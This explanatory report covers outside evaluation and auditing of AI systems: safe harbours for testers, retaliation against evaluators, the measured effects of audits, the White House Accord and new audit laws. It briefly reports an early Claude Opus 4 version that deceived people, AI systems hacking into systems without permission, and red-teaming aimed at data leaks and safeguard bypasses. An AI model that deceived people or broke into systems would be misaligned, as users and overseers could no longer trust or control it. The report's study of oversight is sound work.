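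A patients' group could hardly afford the secure computers, insurance and paperwork that a licence may require, but it might not need a licence. In its analysis of SB 813, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defined a covered audit as a check against state law or an advanced safety standard, and seems to have meant auditors who work for somebody else. A group that tests a public chatbot for its own members would fall outside that definition. The bigger risk is that the chatbot's maker will dismiss a sound report because the group has no licence.

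Kalkar and colleagues propose reducing these problems by matching the requirements to an evaluator's size, approving each evaluator only for particular kinds of work, and letting small specialists join a larger organisation's bid. The nurses could then be approved to judge health advice without showing that they could test a model for hacking skill.

Others question whether the most advanced models need private evaluators. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that because there are only about five leading laboratories, a government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a private industry that has to start from scratch. That argument doesn't extend to the thousands of products built on those models, such as the health chatbot.

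### Pressure that can pass for accountability

A company that objects to an evaluator may be pointing out a real fault or punishing the evaluator for its finding. One way to tell which is to ask whether the company is trying to show that the finding is wrong.

In July 2023 X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over reports that the network failed to act against hateful posts. X accused the center of copying posts in violation of its terms of use and using someone else's login to access a data service. It blamed the center for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. But X did not sue for defamation, so it did not have to prove that the reports were false. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, saying it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed, and the appeal was still pending in December 2025.

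On 23 December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including Imran Ahmed, the same group's chief executive, and the leaders of the German organisation HateAid. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, accused them of organising efforts to make American platforms censor American views. Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so he faced deportation. He sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The government's objection concerned social media, not *Fake Friend*, the test of ChatGPT that his group had published in August. Even so, foreign evaluators living in the United States have reason to note that the government can threaten to deport someone for campaigning about an American company's products.

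Companies can also cut off an evaluator's account without going to court, and this can immediately stop a black-box test. Facebook did this in August 2021 to the New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements. It argued that their browser tool collected other people's data without permission, which the researchers denied. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen around the end of 2023, while he was showing that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films.

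Employees who talk to evaluators are also at risk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job.

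Both accounts could be partly true, since a message about a safety problem can also contain confidential details. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages and the rules. The three researchers fear that the affair has discouraged open disagreement about safety inside OpenAI. If they are right, embedded evaluators will learn less from its staff.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a way to protect testers from lawsuits and account bans in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They noted that AI companies forbade much of what testers have to do, such as trying to get past safeguards, and that researchers had no reliable way to get an exception. An accompanying open letter drew more than 350 signatures.

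A safe harbour would have two parts. In the legal part, a company would promise not to sue people who test its system in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting flaws. In the technical part, it would promise not to suspend their accounts. A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers, for instance at universities, could vet researchers beforehand, or that suspended users could appeal and have someone judge what they did.

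No company can promise protection from the government or from other companies. American copyright law restricts getting around digital locks, for example, and in October 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI models. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacles were the companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not remove.

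*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a larger group that included Longpre and Klyman, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, a programme at each company that accepts reports of all kinds of flaws, and a centre that passes reports on to everyone affected. If the patients' group found a prompt that reliably produced a dangerous dose, it would record the prompt, the chatbot's version and how often the failure occurred. The centre could then warn the providers of other health chatbots built on the same model, including any the group didn't know about.

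So far, companies have mostly adopted the parts of these proposals closest to ordinary computer security. Google's AI bug bounty, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks such as tricking an AI assistant into leaking a user's data. It excludes most harmful answers, so an answer recommending a dangerous dose would not qualify. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to anyone who could get its ChatGPT agent to answer a full set of dangerous biology questions. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, so they could test the agent but not publish their findings. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research that its clients can adopt.

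The European Commission's Code of Practice goes furthest. Signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators who test models already on the market and publish what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or use their findings as threats. A company can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because the details would worsen a serious risk.

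This promise would cover many of the actions described above, including account bans. But it applies only to the most capable models, and it appears in the rules for evaluators the company has selected. A patients' group that tests the public chatbot probably still depends on the maker's ordinary terms of use.

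## Do these evaluations change what companies and governments do?

If a patients' group reports that 14 percent of a health chatbot's answers were bad, the maker might fix the answers or postpone its next version. A newspaper might run the story, a pension fund that owns shares in the maker might ask about it, and a hospital might buy a different chatbot. A harmed patient might use the report in court, or a legislator might cite it in support of a bill. It is usually hard to show that a test caused such a change, because companies update their products all the time and several groups often pressure them at once.

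### Repairs after Gender Shades

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of an audit is *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which followed up on *Gender Shades*, a 2018 comparison of face-analysis programs. *Gender Shades* tested how well programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

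| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The timing suggests that the publicity helped. Estimating how much would require comparing their improvement with that of companies the audit had not named, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for two such companies, Amazon and Kairos. If Amazon's error rate had been 50 percent a year earlier, it would have improved by about 19 points without publicity, as much as Microsoft did. If it had been 31 percent all along,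 the publicity would appear to have had a much larger effect.

The auditors also chose which companies to name rather than picking them at random. A company that attracts an audit may be more visible than its rivals and have more engineers to spare for the next version, so it could be expected to improve faster even without the audit. The biggest gains were for darker-skinned women, but this is weak evidence of the audit's effect because that group had the most errors to remove. The companies may also have done better on these photographs than on other faces, because they knew what kind of test to expect.

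Amazon disputed the 2019 findings, saying the researchers had tested an outdated version and confused face analysis with face recognition. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, and later extended the ban. IBM left the general face-recognition business the same week, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law regulated it. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but the companies acted only when the protests made police contracts embarrassing.

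The effect on government testing is easier to trace. Some of NIST's earlier face recognition tests had reported results by sex and age, but in December 2019 the agency published a large study devoted to differences between demographic groups, and that study discussed *Gender Shades*.

### Fixes and releases in 2025 and 2026

Some companies have linked particular changes to outside findings. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it had fixed two new security holes in its ChatGPT agent within one business day, after the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them. This is about as clear as such evidence gets, because OpenAI said who found the holes, what they were and that it had fixed them. However, the evaluator was a government institute rather than a civil-society coalition, and these were conventional security holes, which engineers can close without changing how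 the model behaves.

In early 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised against using that version inside or outside the company because it deceived people so often in certain situations. Anthropic published this advice in May, when it released a later version with more safety training. But it also said that its own tests had shown much the same problems, so it might have done the extra training without Apollo. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its Mythos model too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public, but does not connect that decision to any outside finding.

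In 2025, two children's advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had testers pose as children on Character.AI and recorded 669 harmful exchanges in 50 hours of conversation with its chatbots. In October, less than two months after the groups published this, the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, but it was also facing lawsuits from bereaved families and a federal inquiry. Similarly, OpenAI introduced parental controls a few weeks after *Fake Friend* was published, but also after the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued the company.

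Microsoft's 2026 statement that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections is more specific, since the company was replying to one test. But nobody has published the results of asking the same questions again, and repeating the test is what made the Gender Shades follow-up useful. A patients' group that wants to know whether its report made a difference could keep 100 of its questions secret and ask them to both the chatbot and a rival, first for the report and again six months later. It still couldn't rule out other causes, but it would have the comparison figures that the 2019 study lacked.

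### Courts

Courts can force a company or a public authority to act. In July 2016, two months after ProPublica published its analysis of defendants' risk scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the complaint of a man whose judge had seen such a score. The court required every report containing a score to include a written warning that some studies had questioned whether the scores rated minority offenders as high risk too often, but it left judges free to ignore that criticism and go on using the scores.

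Facebook agreed to change its advertising system after outside tests and lawsuits. In 2016 ProPublica bought a housing advertisement on the site and was able to exclude Black, Hispanic and Asian American users from seeing it. Facebook promised to stop this, but ProPublica was able to do it again a year later. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, then set up a fictitious property company, ran tests and sued. In the 2019 settlement Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, settled a related case with the Justice Department. It agreed to change the system that decides who sees a housing advertisement, under court supervision and with an outside reviewer checking the results.

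This is probably the best example of outside tests leading to a lasting change in conduct. Repeated tests showed that a voluntary promise had failed, and the Fair Housing Act already made the practice illegal. The change still took almost six years. Someone who tests a chatbot for bad health advice may not have such a clear law to sue under.

### Investors and buyers

Company managers listen to investors more than to most charities. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks large companies on social goals, has run a campaign since 2022 to get technology companies to adopt ethical AI policies. Its *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) counts 64 investors, who together manage $11.3 trillion, and 14 civil-society groups in the campaign. Small teams of investors write to a company and ask for a meeting, using the Alliance's research on what the company has published.

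| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies that responded in some way, 2022 to 2025 | 52 of 76 |
| Companies that met investors online | 31 of 76 |
| Companies that published their first AI principles, among the original targets | 19 of 44 |
| Companies with public AI principles, among all 200 that the Alliance tracks | 52 in 2023, 71 in 2024 |
| Companies with a formal body for AI governance, among all 200 | 19 in 2023, 41 in 2024 |

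The Alliance describes a correlation between the companies it approached and those that published new principles, and says some companies privately confirmed that investors had prompted or hastened the decision. These confirmations are better evidence than timing alone, but the report doesn't name or count the companies that gave them. It also doesn't show how often companies that lacked principles and weren't approached went on to publish them. The campaign began in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared and made AI policy a pressing subject for large companies, so many of the 19 might have published something anyway.

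Publishing principles is a modest step. The Alliance calls it a "safe" disclosure and says that evidence of how companies apply their principles remains scarce. It reports that, among companies with published principles, the share that mention human rights fell from 60 to 53 percent. The number that mention them rose from about 31 to about 38, so the share fell because companies that had newly published principles mentioned human rights less often. The report does describe some changes in practice. SAP, a German software company, puts every AI project through an ethics assessment and has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years, but the Alliance doesn't credit the campaign with this.

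The largest companies were the hardest to reach. Of the five biggest technology companies, only Microsoft took an active part, while Amazon, Apple and Alphabet barely responded. A company worth trillions can ignore a shareholder with a small stake. The Alliance now wants investors to name companies that don't respond and to file shareholder resolutions.

There is less evidence about buyers. A hospital could refuse to buy the health chatbot until its maker fixed the faults, which might work faster than a lawsuit. Some vendors evidently expect customers to ask for proof. Avani Desai (2026), whose company sells this kind of assessment, describes in *Schellman CEO* a new service that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. But such services don't show that customers reject sellers with bad results, and buyers and sellers usually don't publish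 the reasons for a purchase.

### New York City's hiring law

A law can require audits that outsiders would otherwise have to conduct uninvited. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* describes the theory that applicants would check the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, leading employers to choose better ones.

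To see whether employers complied, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues describe a longer search that took hundreds of hours. By November 2024 they had found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits. These came from about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to manage job applications.

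These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. City officials wrote rules that cover a tool only if its output outweighs the employer's other criteria or overrules human judgement. A company can say that its recruiters make the decisions, and an outsider can't check this from a website. The students call the result "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit might be a violation or might be legal. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research showing that industry lobbying helped narrow the definition and keep disability, age and pregnancy out of the audits.

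Even after publishing an audit, an employer doesn't have to act on the results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a group advances divided by the rate for the group that advances most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

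Missing data can also hide a bad ratio. Suppose another 50 women applied without stating their sex, and 10 of them advanced. The women's rate would then be 50 out of 150, or 0.33, and the true ratio would be 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such gaps, they found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8.

Employers had little to gain from publishing their audits. A poor ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while an employer that posted nothing ran little risk. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one possible violation among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*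 (2026). The city also keeps no public register of audits, and some employers overwrite last year's audit with the new one, so an applicant would struggle to find or compare them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

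National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out the four layers of control that companies developing and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems without permission.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
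3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the internal and external auditors' reports and makes sure the company deals with them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It has no penalties, no agency to supervise the companies and no official certificate. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

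The external layer is the vaguest. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. The accord doesn't rule this out, whereas the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of the same month would.

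Seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a similar promise in 2023, when they told the White House that independent experts would carry out some of their security testing. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology. The 2026 accord adds the board committee and asks evaluators to examine a company's controls as well as its models, but the company still chooses the evaluator.

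Civil society's tests were probably not the main cause of the accord. NPR and Basu both link it to a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, including some that the companies disclosed themselves. Outside evaluators helped explain one of these, the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would have alarmed the public without them. The evaluators probably contributed most by being available, with working methods and some experience inside companies, when politicians and executives wanted a remedy.

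### Laws that require or reward outside evaluation

Several laws now refer to outside evaluation, but few of them compel it.

| Law | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | A yearly independent bias audit and a public summary |
| EU Digital Services Act, fully in force since 2024 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Independent audits of whether they comply with the act |
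| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Independent tests, with exceptions, for companies that sign the voluntary code |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | The largest frontier developers | Disclosure of how they use outside evaluators |
| Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |

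Connecticut does not require evaluation but rewards it by letting a verified company use its verification as evidence in court. Accounts differ on whether New York State's 2025 law for frontier developers requires an independent audit. WTOP News reports that it requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply, while Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* calls Illinois the first state to require any third-party audits.

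The Illinois law is the strongest in the United States. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. They check whether the developer substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Such fines may have little effect on a company with a billion-dollar safety budget, but a published report that it had broken its own safety rules would matter to it.

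OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. That concern is reasonable because the field has few agreed tests. The state has until 2028 to narrow the auditors' discretion.

The influence of civil-society evaluators on these laws is hard to see in public records. Illinois's rules on expertise and conflicts of interest resemble parts of AEF-1, but they also resemble the rules for financial auditors, and the published accounts of the law don't mention the Forum. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, cited a mass shooting, an attack on a water utility and Anthropic's own warning about its Mythos model in arguing for it, rather than test results.

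Evaluators seem to have more influence on how officials carry out a law once it exists. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) advises California on SB 53, including which companies the law should cover and how to sort incident reports. One co-author, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, and another has since joined the state office that receives the reports. The advice is useful, but it comes partly from people whose organisations would do the evaluating.

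None of the American laws helps a patients' group that tests a public chatbot from outside. The closest provision is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to give researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to publicly available data. The European Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros in December 2025, partly for obstructing that access. The rule would cover a health chatbot only if it belonged to one of those platforms.
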